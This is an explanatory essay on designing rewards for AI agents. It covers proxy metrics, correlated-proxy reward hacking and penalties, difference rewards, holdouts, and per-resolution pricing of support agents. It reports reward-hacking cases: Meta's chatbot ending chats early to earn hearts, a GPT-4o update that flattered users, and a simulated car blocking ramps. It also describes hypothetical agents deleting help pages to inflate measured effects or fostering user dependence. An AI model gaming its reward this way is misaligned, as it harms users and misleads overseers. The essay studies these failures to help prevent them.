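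Analysts can subtract an estimate of the shared error, but this works less well when true effects are tiny compared with the noise. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examined 69 candidate proxies for short-term profit across 262 experiments from one company. Profit was the least reliably measured metric. In the simulations that had validated a standard correction, at least 97.6% of the variation in estimated effects on the goal metric came from true effects rather than noise, but no metric in the company's archive was that reliable.

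The same paper argues that the shared error can help rank proxies. This should work when metrics that correlate with profit across customers also respond to the same changes as profit does. It would fail for the newsletter, where the shared error would make opens look like a good proxy.

Even a perfect record of past effects covers only the kinds of change that the company has tried. If its old experiments tested products, opens will have a good record, but that record won't show that opens can be a poor guide to the goal when the team starts testing subject lines.

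### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta chose a reward for its chatbot based on a correlation across users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users can add to messages they like. Users hearted only about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers wanted a signal that reflected lasting satisfaction, so they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying (an odds ratio of 1.08). If 50% of users with the lower share stayed, about 52% of those with the higher share would. The odds ratio for thumbs-up was 1.05. The analysis adjusted for several things, including how many prompts a user wrote on the first day. But people who already like chatbots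 may both give more hearts and keep coming back, whatever the chatbot writes.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had directly trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. This is good evidence that the score predicts hearts, but it doesn't show whether hearts lead people to stay.

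Meta trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. It randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

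The high-weight version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. A goodbye is a sign that the conversation went well enough for the user to end it warmly, but saying goodbye early does not improve the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

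*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this feature-level exploitation, in which training amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores but do not cause success. However, most of the 28% increase in hearts must have causes other than the goodbyes, which rose by only about two percentage points of all messages. Even if each extra goodbye was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, together they would have raised the total by about 2%. The researchers noticed that the chatbot had also become more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

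The paper reports live test results only for hearts and leaves retention to future work. Meta had already assigned users at random, so it could have directly tested its reason for choosing hearts by comparing how many users in each group were active in the second week.

The original correlation gave little reason to expect a visible gain. A 28% increase takes hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. Even if the association between hearts and staying were entirely causal, this would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The cheerful tone could still have affected retention in other ways, for better or worse. The lower helpfulness scores are concerning, though they also come from a reward model, not users.

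### Testing the goal after each round of training

Another Meta team checked its target, engagement, more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. The main reward came from people who compared pairs of answers, and after the public launch the team tested each new version's effect on engagement in a randomized seven-day experiment.

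Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased both breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which people used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among those who used it at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth alone would be a poor measure, because a model can raise it by driving away people who chat only a little. That is unlikely to explain the gains here, because breadth also rose.

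Version 12 was the exception. Its answers to user prompts beat the previous version's in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version won only 43.7% of comparisons by the reward model trained on internal conversations, which could have warned the team. The team now tries to keep a new version's win rate in the reward model's comparisons below 65%. Later versions that followed this rule did well, but one failure is weak evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%.

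The team also considered training directly on reactions like those Han and colleagues used, but decided against it. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was probably thanking them or wishing them good night. They often gave none to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later, so a model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers higher than questions. The reward models' scores also reflected users' satisfaction with earlier messages instead of the quality of the latest one. These problems could explain both the goodbyes and the missing follow-up questions in the heart study. Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples.

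OpenAI had a similar problem, which a live test did not reveal. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

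Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But it scored well on standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it in a randomized test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The test could not expose the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. People who enjoy flattery give more thumbs-up both in training data and in a live test. Meta's engagement tests caught the problem with version 12 because they measured something the reward model had only estimated. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward. The company has since added tests for flattery and says it will block a launch over such concerns even when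 live tests look good.

Engagement is also a proxy. People may spend more time with a chatbot without being better off, and a system could raise engagement by manipulating them.

### Why correlation under past behaviour guarantees little

Each of these rewards correlated with something its designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of such correlations. The base policy is the way a system or person behaves before any optimization. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

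One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a system trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

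Human drivers hardly ever block a ramp, so doing so barely affects the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Suppose good driving scores +1 on both, bad driving scores −1 on both, and the two are equally common. One time in 10,000, a driver instead blocks a ramp, which scores +3 on the proxy and −10 on the goal. The correlation among human drivers is 0.99, but a system that maximizes the proxy will block the ramp every time.

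Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) × √χ²].

χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has shifted from the base policy's. To calculate it, we divide how often the new policy produces each combination of situation and action by how often the base policy did, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. A policy that always blocks the ramp does so 10,000 times as often as the base policy, so its χ² is 9,999. A policy that raises the share of good driving from half to three-quarters has a χ² of 0.25.

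| New behaviour | Change in proxy | Change in goal | Guaranteed minimum change in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driving three-quarters of the time | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.44 |
| Always blocking the ramp | +3.0 | −9.9 | −10.0 |

When a metric's correlation with the goal is 0.99, optimizing the metric through a modest change in behaviour is guaranteed to bring a worthwhile gain, but a large change can be disastrous. With a weaker correlation, smaller changes can be harmful.

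### Penalizing large shifts in behaviour

The formula suggests a remedy, which is to maximize the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = (standard deviation of the proxy) × √(1 − r²).

Chatbot developers already use a penalty of this kind, but it usually compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often whole situations arise. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In their simulation of insulin treatment, a proxy that counts the cost of insulin leads the system to give slightly less than normal at each step, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also rises much faster than the usual one as a behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy.

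They tested the method in five environments. The figures below are median true rewards, and higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Chatbot | Watering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
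| Proxy, new penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty gave much worse results than the base policy in every case. Training with the new penalty achieved about 85% of the gain available from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage from decisions. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model.

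These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers tried different strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward easily enough to choose the penalty this way would have less need for a proxy.

The penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy, but the guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are cases where a policy could improve both rewards but the formula never guarantees an improvement. In the newsletter example, opens and spending correlate because of readers' interest, which the system doesn't control. If no subject line affects spending, the guaranteed improvement can't rise above zero, however strong the correlation across readers.

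### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' method optimizes the proxy and penalizes shifts in behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. They then train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. If P is the improvement in the proxy, in standard deviations, the system maximizes

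rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Subtracting P² avoids penalizing a shift in behaviour that simply follows the proxy. In the driving example, this raises the guaranteed gain from better driving from 0.44 to 0.49, close to the actual gain of 0.50. It makes almost no difference to the guarantee for blocking the ramp, since P² is 9 and χ² is 9,999.

Across the environments tested, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and similar results on the actual true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, its results were also higher on average and varied less across 1,000 possible true rewards drawn at each of several correlations. The worst-case comparison favours a method trained for the worst case, so the results on randomly drawn rewards are more persuasive.

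They also found that part of the older method's weakness came from its implementation. The method uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and that network had too little training, so the system still entered some situations that the base policy never produced. With more training, this happened less often and the system's worst-case results improved.

Neither method gives any information about situations that the base policy never produces, because past behaviour places no limit on how bad they might be. The researchers left such cases out of their worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred. They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards, but the version performed worse when the true reward included a feature absent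 from its training.

Both methods also need a value for r. The researchers tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. To estimate it, a developer would have to measure the true reward on at least a sample of past behaviour. With the same access to the true reward, the developer could also randomize some of the system's actions and measure their effects on the goal.

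## Writing rewards that pay for what an agent causes

A developer who can measure the goal still has to turn it into a reward. Rewarding an AI agent for its causal effect, as the marketing record seems to suggest, often leads to the same behaviour as rewarding it for the outcome level, so it helps to know when the behaviour would differ.

### When subtracting a baseline changes nothing

Suppose a company rewards a support agent for the total number of customers whose problems end, including customers the agent never dealt with. Many of these problems would have ended without the agent. Subtracting the number of those problems makes the reward measure the agent's causal effect, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the highest reward, because that number is the same whatever the agent does.

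The same is true of a single decision. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and let b(s) be a baseline that depends only on the situation. The expected reward after subtraction is

Σ π(a|s)·[R(s, a) − b(s)] = Σ π(a|s)·R(s, a) − b(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the matching proof for policy gradient methods, which train an agent by making well-rewarded actions more probable. If ∇ stands for the rate of change as training adjusts the agent, the baseline's average contribution to an update is

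b(s)·∇Σ π(a|s) = b(s)·∇1 = 0.

The baseline can make the updates much less noisy, but the agent's objective stays the same.

Developers of language models already use this result. They sample several answers to a prompt and subtract the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the average update stays correct if the baseline is independent of the answer, given the prompt. This baseline compares an answer with the model's other answers, not with what would have happened to the user without the model. A training method can therefore subtract a baseline and still reward the level of the outcome rather than the model's effect on it.

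A baseline changes the agent's incentives when the agent's choices affect the baseline. If the reward covers only the tickets a support agent handles, and the agent picks its tickets, it also picks their baselines. If someone else assigns the tickets and the agent must work on every one, it can't affect the baselines, so a reward for resolved tickets gives it the right incentive.

An agent that can stay silent also chooses which cases it handles. Suppose 90% of problems of a certain kind are resolved if the agent stays silent and 85% if it steps in. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each problem resolved after it steps in, it averages 0.85 for stepping in and 0 for staying silent, even though stepping in makes a resolution less likely. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of agents that offer unrequested help, calls learning the causal value of intervention relative to silence a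 central next step. The evidence it reviews comes mostly from constructed samples, offline replay and short simulations.

Confounded logs can mislead an agent even if its reward is correct. If staff mainly helped customers with hopeless problems, an agent that learns from their records may conclude that help makes things worse.

### A queue of 1,000 tickets

Suppose a shop gets 1,000 support tickets a week and its agent has time for 300.

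| Ticket | Number | Resolved without help | Resolved with help | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 400 | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| Refund forms | 300 | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| Account disputes | 300 | 5% | 10% | +5 |

Most late parcels arrive whether or not anyone answers the ticket. With no agent at all, customers would end the week with 435 resolved tickets. The results of spending all the agent's time on one kind of ticket are:

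| The agent handles 300 | Resolved among handled tickets | Resolutions caused | Resolved in the whole queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 285 | 15 | 450 |
| Refund forms | 210 | 150 | 585 |
| Account disputes | 30 | 15 | 450 |

If the shop rewards the agent for each resolution it handles, the agent will choose late parcels. It will report a 95% success rate but cause only 15 resolutions, whereas picking tickets at random would cause about 56. The agent will choose refund forms if the shop rewards either its causal effect or resolutions across all 1,000 tickets, since refund forms bring that total to 585 rather than 450. If it started with the customers least likely to manage alone, it would choose account disputes and do no better than with late parcels.

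A reward for the whole queue gives the right incentive without a baseline estimate, but it is noisy. The weekly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 tickets, while swapping one parcel ticket for one refund ticket raises the expected total by only 0.45. To detect that difference at two standard errors, the agent would need about 4,000 weeks with the swap and 4,000 without it. If it looked only at the two tickets, about ten weeks of each would be enough. An agent that experiments with its whole plan would learn faster, because moving all 300 places from parcels to refunds raises the expected total by 135.

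### Difference rewards

A difference reward has the same best policy as a reward for the whole queue but removes much of the noise. If G is the total outcome, it is

D = G(agent's action, everyone else's actions) − G(default action, everyone else's actions).

If the default is to help nobody, D is 150 for the refund plan and 15 for the parcel plan. Any action that raises D also raises G, since the agent's action does not affect the subtracted term.

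David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea at NASA. They called one version the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) tested it on a simulated bar. Every week, 168 customers each choose one of seven nights. A night with x customers is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six customers and close to zero when the bar is packed. The best arrangement puts six customers on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

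The researchers compared three rewards for each customer: the value of the whole week, an equal share of the value of the chosen night, and the difference reward. If a seventh customer joins a night that already has six, the night's value falls from 2.21 to 2.18. The newcomer still receives 0.31 under an equal share, but −0.03 under the difference reward.

In a typical run, the weekly value after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the whole-week reward and 3.25 with equal shares. The whole-week reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. Equal shares led customers to spread evenly over seven overcrowded nights.

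The equal shares add up exactly to the week's total value, so dividing credit without double counting is not enough to give agents the right incentives. The same is true when an advertiser divides credit for each sale among several ads.

Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a difference reward stays aligned with the total whatever default the designer picks. The default still affects how noisy the reward is. They got better results by subtracting the average outcome over the agent's possible actions. In their test, each agent decided whether to include one faulty sensor in a group, with the goal of making the sensors' errors cancel out. With 1,000 sensors, agents using this reward did up to twenty times better than a simple search.

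Difference rewards can take a lot of work to calculate because they depend on what would have happened under the default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that this usually requires a simulator, with a separate simulation for each agent, and that a suitable default can be hard to choose. Their method, COMA, instead trains a network called a critic to predict the team's return from everyone's actions. COMA then compares the predicted return for an agent's action with the average predicted return over the actions that agent might have taken, holding its teammates' actions fixed.

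Suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 if an agent attacks and 4 if it retreats, and the agent currently attacks two-thirds of the time. The average is 8, so the reward is +2 for attacking and −4 for retreating. Weighted by how often the agent does each, the rewards average zero, and the baseline again leaves the objective unchanged. In battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better on average than other methods of its type. But any errors in the critic's predictions carry over into the reward.

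Developers now apply the same idea to teams of language models. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), they can either rerun a task with one part changed or use a model to predict the result. Rerunning is easier than with a robot, because a developer can restore the text up to a given message, substitute another message and let the team continue. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes rerunning from that point instead of predicting each alternative's value.

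*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent at a time and measures how the team's result changes. This doesn't work for the agent that writes the final answer, since removing it would leave no answer to score. The computation required also grows with the length of the task and the number of messages, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out. Testing one alternative to each of 40 messages takes 40 partial reruns.

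Removing an agent can also distort comparisons between decisions. *The Trace Is the State* shows that removing the agent shifts the credit for every alternative message at a given decision by the same amount. The best message at that decision still ranks first, but the size of the shift varies between decisions, so a developer can't use these credits to compare decisions. Similarly, in the ticket queue, a ticket's baseline matters when the agent decides which ticket to answer, but not when it decides how to answer a given ticket.

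Reruns can also measure the effect of something an agent uses, such as stored memories. *UpliftMem* (2026) defines the uplift of a set of memories as an agent's expected performance on a task with them minus its expected performance without them. Each comparison requires extra runs, so the method skips comparisons that are unlikely to change which set it chooses.

### Holdouts for agents

A developer can rerun a coding task in a copy of the software, but can't have a customer go through the same problem again without the agent. The developer can instead withhold the agent from some cases chosen at random.

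Suppose the shop randomly withholds help from 10% of the refund tickets, or 30 a week, and uses the freed time on parcels. The agent then causes 13.5 fewer resolutions a week, down from 150. After one week, the shop will know the effect on refund tickets to within about 15 percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 50 points from zero. If the agent handled parcels instead, the shop would need about five weeks to distinguish an effect of 5 points from zero.

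The shop can turn a holdout into a reward in two ways. Let Y be 1 if a ticket ends up resolved and 0 if not, let T be 1 if the agent helped and 0 if the shop held the ticket out, and let p be the probability of help. One reward with the right average is

T·Y/p − (1 − T)·Y/(1 − p).

When p is 0.9, the agent earns 1.11 for each handled ticket that is resolved and loses 10 for each held-out ticket that is resolved. On parcels, the reward averages 0.05, which is the true effect, but its standard deviation is about 3.2.

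The other way is to use the held-out tickets to predict each ticket's chance of resolution without help, then subtract that prediction from the result:

reward for a handled ticket = Y − predicted μ0(x).

With accurate predictions, the average is still 0.05 for parcels and 0.50 for refund forms, and the standard deviation for parcels falls to about 0.22. The predictions have to come from a model trained on tickets that the shop held out at random, not on tickets the agent chose to skip. If the agent skips the hopeless refund cases, a model trained on skipped tickets will underestimate how many of the other cases would have ended well without help.

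The shop also has to decide what to randomize. Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, randomized its staff instead of individual chats when it tested an AI support agent in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in the treated group supervised the AI on a small set of standard problems and dealt with everything else themselves. Workers in the control group handled all their own chats.

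| Effect of the AI agent | Standard problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | No significant change | No significant change |
| Customer rating (out of 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 |

Workers with an AI agent appear to have given more attention to the chats they still handled themselves, which improved the ratings of those chats. If Taobao had randomized individual chats within each worker's load, the control chats would also have benefited, and the comparison would not have measured this improvement.

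A developer who rewards an agent for its causal effect has to specify what the agent is compared with. The control customers in this experiment got help from a person. The AI agent did not detectably increase the number of problems solved compared with that help. It saved time, but customers liked it less. It might still have solved many problems that would have gone unsolved without any help.

### Paying support agents per resolution

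Companies that sell AI support agents increasingly charge by outcome, so their income depends on how success is defined. Intercom charges $0.99 for each problem its agent, Fin, resolves, and $9.99 when Fin finds a promising sales prospect. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a problem counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. The problem therefore counts as resolved even if the customer leaves frustrated after an answer, although Intercom doesn't charge if Fin notices the frustration and passes the chat to a person. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

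Zendesk's established plans charge $1.50 to $2 per resolution. A resolution counts only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI check finds that the agent dealt with the problem, as Anna Tutova reports in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (2026). In November 2026, the company introduced another plan, which starts at $0.99 per issue resolved in a conversation, whether by AI, a person or both.

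Salesforce began charging per resolution for its Help Agent in July 2026. It doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person or gives negative feedback. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists resolved conversations, upsells and "saved" cancellations among the outcomes that clients can pay for. OpenAI has started letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

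The published pricing terms of Intercom, Zendesk, Salesforce and Sierra don't mention a holdout. Private contracts may include one, but the public definitions all describe what happened after the agent answered, not what would have happened without it. The software needed for a comparison exists. Decagon advertises randomized tests with a permanent control group in *Experiments*, but its examples compare versions of an agent, such as one with shorter voice replies, and it doesn't link the tests to billing.

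If an agent answered all 1,000 tickets in the shop's queue, 620 would end up resolved, 185 of them because of the agent. At $0.99 per resolution, the shop would pay about $614, or $3.32 for each resolution that the agent caused. This could still be a good price if the shop would otherwise pay staff to answer every ticket. The shop would then be paying mainly to save staff time, and tickets about late parcels take up that time too.

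There are other good arguments for this kind of pricing. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which applies the economic theory of contracts to AI, points out that charging for each unit of text rewards long answers and that a flat subscription rewards cutting quality to save money. In a typical deployment, the agent is also the first to answer every chat, so it can't spend all its time on late parcels. The error in the ticket example becomes more likely if the vendor can influence which chats the agent takes.

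Paying for saved cancellations is harder to defend. Most customers on a high-risk list would have stayed without an offer, and retention calls can drive people away. A vendor paid whenever a customer stays after a conversation will profit from talking to customers who were never going to leave. Sierra compares its pricing to paying for conversions in online marketing, where the same rule credits ads with purchases people would have made anyway.

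A customer's silence is also weak evidence that a problem is over. At Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. That figure covers mostly human help on one site, so it doesn't measure how often Fin or Zendesk charges for an unsolved problem. But it suggests that a buyer should check for repeat contacts on every channel for at least a week.

Vendors can also change which outcomes they count. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (March 2026) announced that the company would also charge when Fin completes a configured procedure that ends by handing the customer to a person. Intercom reasonably argues that this work saves staff time, but that is a different benefit from resolving the customer's problem. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) announced that the success rate clients see would include unverified resolutions, though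 Zendesk would still charge only for verified ones. The company warned clients that their success rates might rise as a result, so a higher rate after May 2026 doesn't necessarily mean a better agent.

The seller often decides whether it has earned its fee. Zendesk, for example, says it evaluates the quality and completeness of each outcome itself. *Teaming Up with AI* describes such evaluation as noisy, costly and often done by another AI. A trade article, *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*, advises buyers to get a written definition of a resolution.

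A buyer can't tell from a written definition how many resolutions the agent caused. To measure this, the buyer could send a random 5% of chats to its staff, or to its ordinary help pages, and compare the share of customers in each group who still have the problem a week later. It could keep paying per resolution, which is simple to bill, and use the measured effect to decide what price is worth paying.

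### Design rules from the marketing record

The evidence from marketing supports six rules for rewarding an agent:

1. Count outcomes for everyone the agent could have helped, including people it left alone. Response models failed because they ignored what customers would buy without a letter.
2. If that total is too noisy, reward each handled case by its result minus a predicted baseline, and fit the prediction to cases held out at random.
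3. Subtract the cost of acting, and measure the effect on the goal itself. A retention discount can reduce churn and lose money, and Meta's chatbot earned more hearts while its helpfulness scores fell.
4. Keep a small holdout running after launch. Gordon and colleagues' model of advertising effects became less accurate when they applied it to later years.
5. Use a simple prediction of outcomes if an experiment shows that it ranks cases well by effect. It did at least as well as uplift models on Criteo's data.
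6. Have someone other than the agent or its seller choose the holdout and judge the results. An ad platform that earns money from credited sales has little reason to discover that it caused few of them.

Some of these rules are better supported or apply more widely than others. The first follows from arithmetic and applies to any agent that can choose its cases. The second works only while the agent can't influence the predicted baseline, because an agent that can lower the baseline will get a higher reward without helping anyone. The fifth rests largely on advertising data from one company, so a developer should test it before relying on it.

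### Where agents differ from mailings

Sending a letter is a single action, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone knows the result. This makes it much harder to evaluate a new policy with old randomized data. If an agent makes 20 yes-or-no decisions and a developer randomizes each one evenly, only about one run in a million will match a given policy on all 20.

A developer can instead randomize whole tasks, which measures the agent's overall effect but not which step produced it. Another option is to randomize only a few chosen moments, as *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) does. It randomizes interventions during an agent's run, such as checking its current output, and uses a relatively small set of those runs to estimate how various rules for intervening would perform. The effect of a check depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the estimates may no longer hold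 once the developer retrains the agent.

In the Taobao data, when workers took over a chat on their own initiative, repeat contacts were 3.2 points lower than in similar chats handled entirely by people, though this could be due to chance. When they took over because software had detected a frustrated customer, repeat contacts were 6 points higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention works better. That is plausible, but workers chose which chats to take over early and may have picked the ones that were easiest to resolve. Prompting workers to take over at random times would separate the two explanations.

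Rare outcomes are a problem for mailings too, but they matter more when the outcome is a serious accident. Suppose an agent that monitors computer networks cuts the rate of break-ins from 2 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 10,000. A developer would need about 120,000 sessions with the agent and 120,000 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. Learning which sessions benefit most would take about five million of each kind under Radcliffe and Surry's rule. The developer would probably have to reward something more common, such as the number of suspicious files removed, and then worry about whether removing more files prevents break-ins.

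A crisis line can't ignore one caller in ten to create a holdout, the way a shop can leave a refund form unanswered for a week. Where help is scarce, some people will go without it anyway, so a lottery among equally urgent cases can create a holdout without reducing the total amount of help. Where everyone must get help, a developer can randomize callers between two acceptable kinds, such as an AI agent supervised by a counsellor and a counsellor alone. This measures the agent's effect relative to the counsellor, which is usually what the service needs to know. If that is unacceptable too, the service can reward the agent for the outcomes of everyone who calls, whether or not the agent spoke to them. The service won't learn how much of the result the agent caused, but the agent will have no reason to favour callers who would have been fine without it.

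## How an agent can exploit a reward for causal effect

A causal effect is the difference between outcomes with and without treatment, so an agent can increase it either by helping the people it treats or by making things worse for the people it doesn't. Difference rewards avoid this problem because the agent's action can't change the term they subtract. Outside a simulator, however, an agent can often change what happens to people it doesn't treat.

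### Making the untreated group worse off

Suppose the shop's support agent can edit the help pages as well as answer tickets. The shop randomly holds out 10% of its 300 weekly refund tickets. It rewards the agent for the difference in resolution rates between handled and held-out tickets, multiplied by the number of tickets handled. If the agent deletes the refund instructions from the help pages, fewer held-out tickets will be resolved, while the customers it helps will do as well as before, so its reward will rise.

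| | Instructions online | Instructions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved with help | 70% | 70% |
| Resolved without help | 20% | 5% |
| Measured effect (points) | 50 | 65 |
| Agent's weekly reward | 135 | 175.5 |
| Refund tickets resolved per week | 195 | 190.5 |

The agent's reward rises by 30% although the agent has helped nobody. The agent doesn't have to plan this, because if it tries many edits during training, the reward will reinforce any that happen to widen the gap.

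The incentive is even stronger if the shop uses the weighted reward from the previous section, which deducts far more for a resolved held-out ticket than it adds for a resolved handled one. Stopping one held-out customer from getting a refund then raises the reward as much as resolving nine more handled tickets.

Hiding from the agent which tickets are in the holdout doesn't help, because everyone uses the same help pages. The shop could predict the baseline from held-out tickets it collected before the agent could edit anything. Deleting the instructions would then not increase the agent's reward, but the prediction would become outdated as products and customers changed.

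The shop should also watch the held-out resolution rate. A week or two of data from before the edit, and as much from after it, would probably be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 5%. But the drop in total resolutions is so small that detecting it would take about 24 weeks of data from each period.

### Making people depend on the agent

An agent can also lower the baseline of the people it helps if they gradually lose the ability to manage without it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems than students without it. When the researchers took the tutor away, these students did 17% worse than those who had never had it.

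This could distort a reward. Suppose both percentages apply to the same test, on which students who never had the tutor score 40. Students using the tutor would then score 59.2, and students who have lost it would score 33.2. A school that measures the tutor's effect by withdrawing it from a random group of users will find a gain of 26 points, but the gain over never having had the tutor is only 19.2 points. The other 6.8 points are damage that the tutor caused, which the school has counted as a benefit.

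An agent can help people without making them dependent on it. The experiment included a second tutor with safeguards for learning, which raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. A reward based on withdrawal would still have favoured this tutor, because its benefit during practice was much larger. The reward becomes dangerous when two designs help about equally and one leaves people less able to manage without help.

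Skilled professionals may also get worse at working without AI once they start using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or season could explain the fall. If AI caused the fall, a hospital that began comparing assisted and unassisted procedures only afterwards would overstate AI's benefit by six percentage points.

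### Finding the people who can be moved

If a developer rewards a harmful outcome, measuring causal effects accurately can make the harm worse. Suppose a betting site can send 1,000 bonus offers, either to regular customers or to people trying to stop gambling. An offer raises the share who bet from 90% to 91% among the regular customers and from 10% to 35% among those trying to stop.

Betting offers cause 10 more people to bet if a response model targets regular bettors, but 250 more if an uplift model targets people trying to stop. The response model does less harm because most of its offers go to people who would have bet anyway. A better experiment would only help the uplift model find more people whom the offer can tempt.

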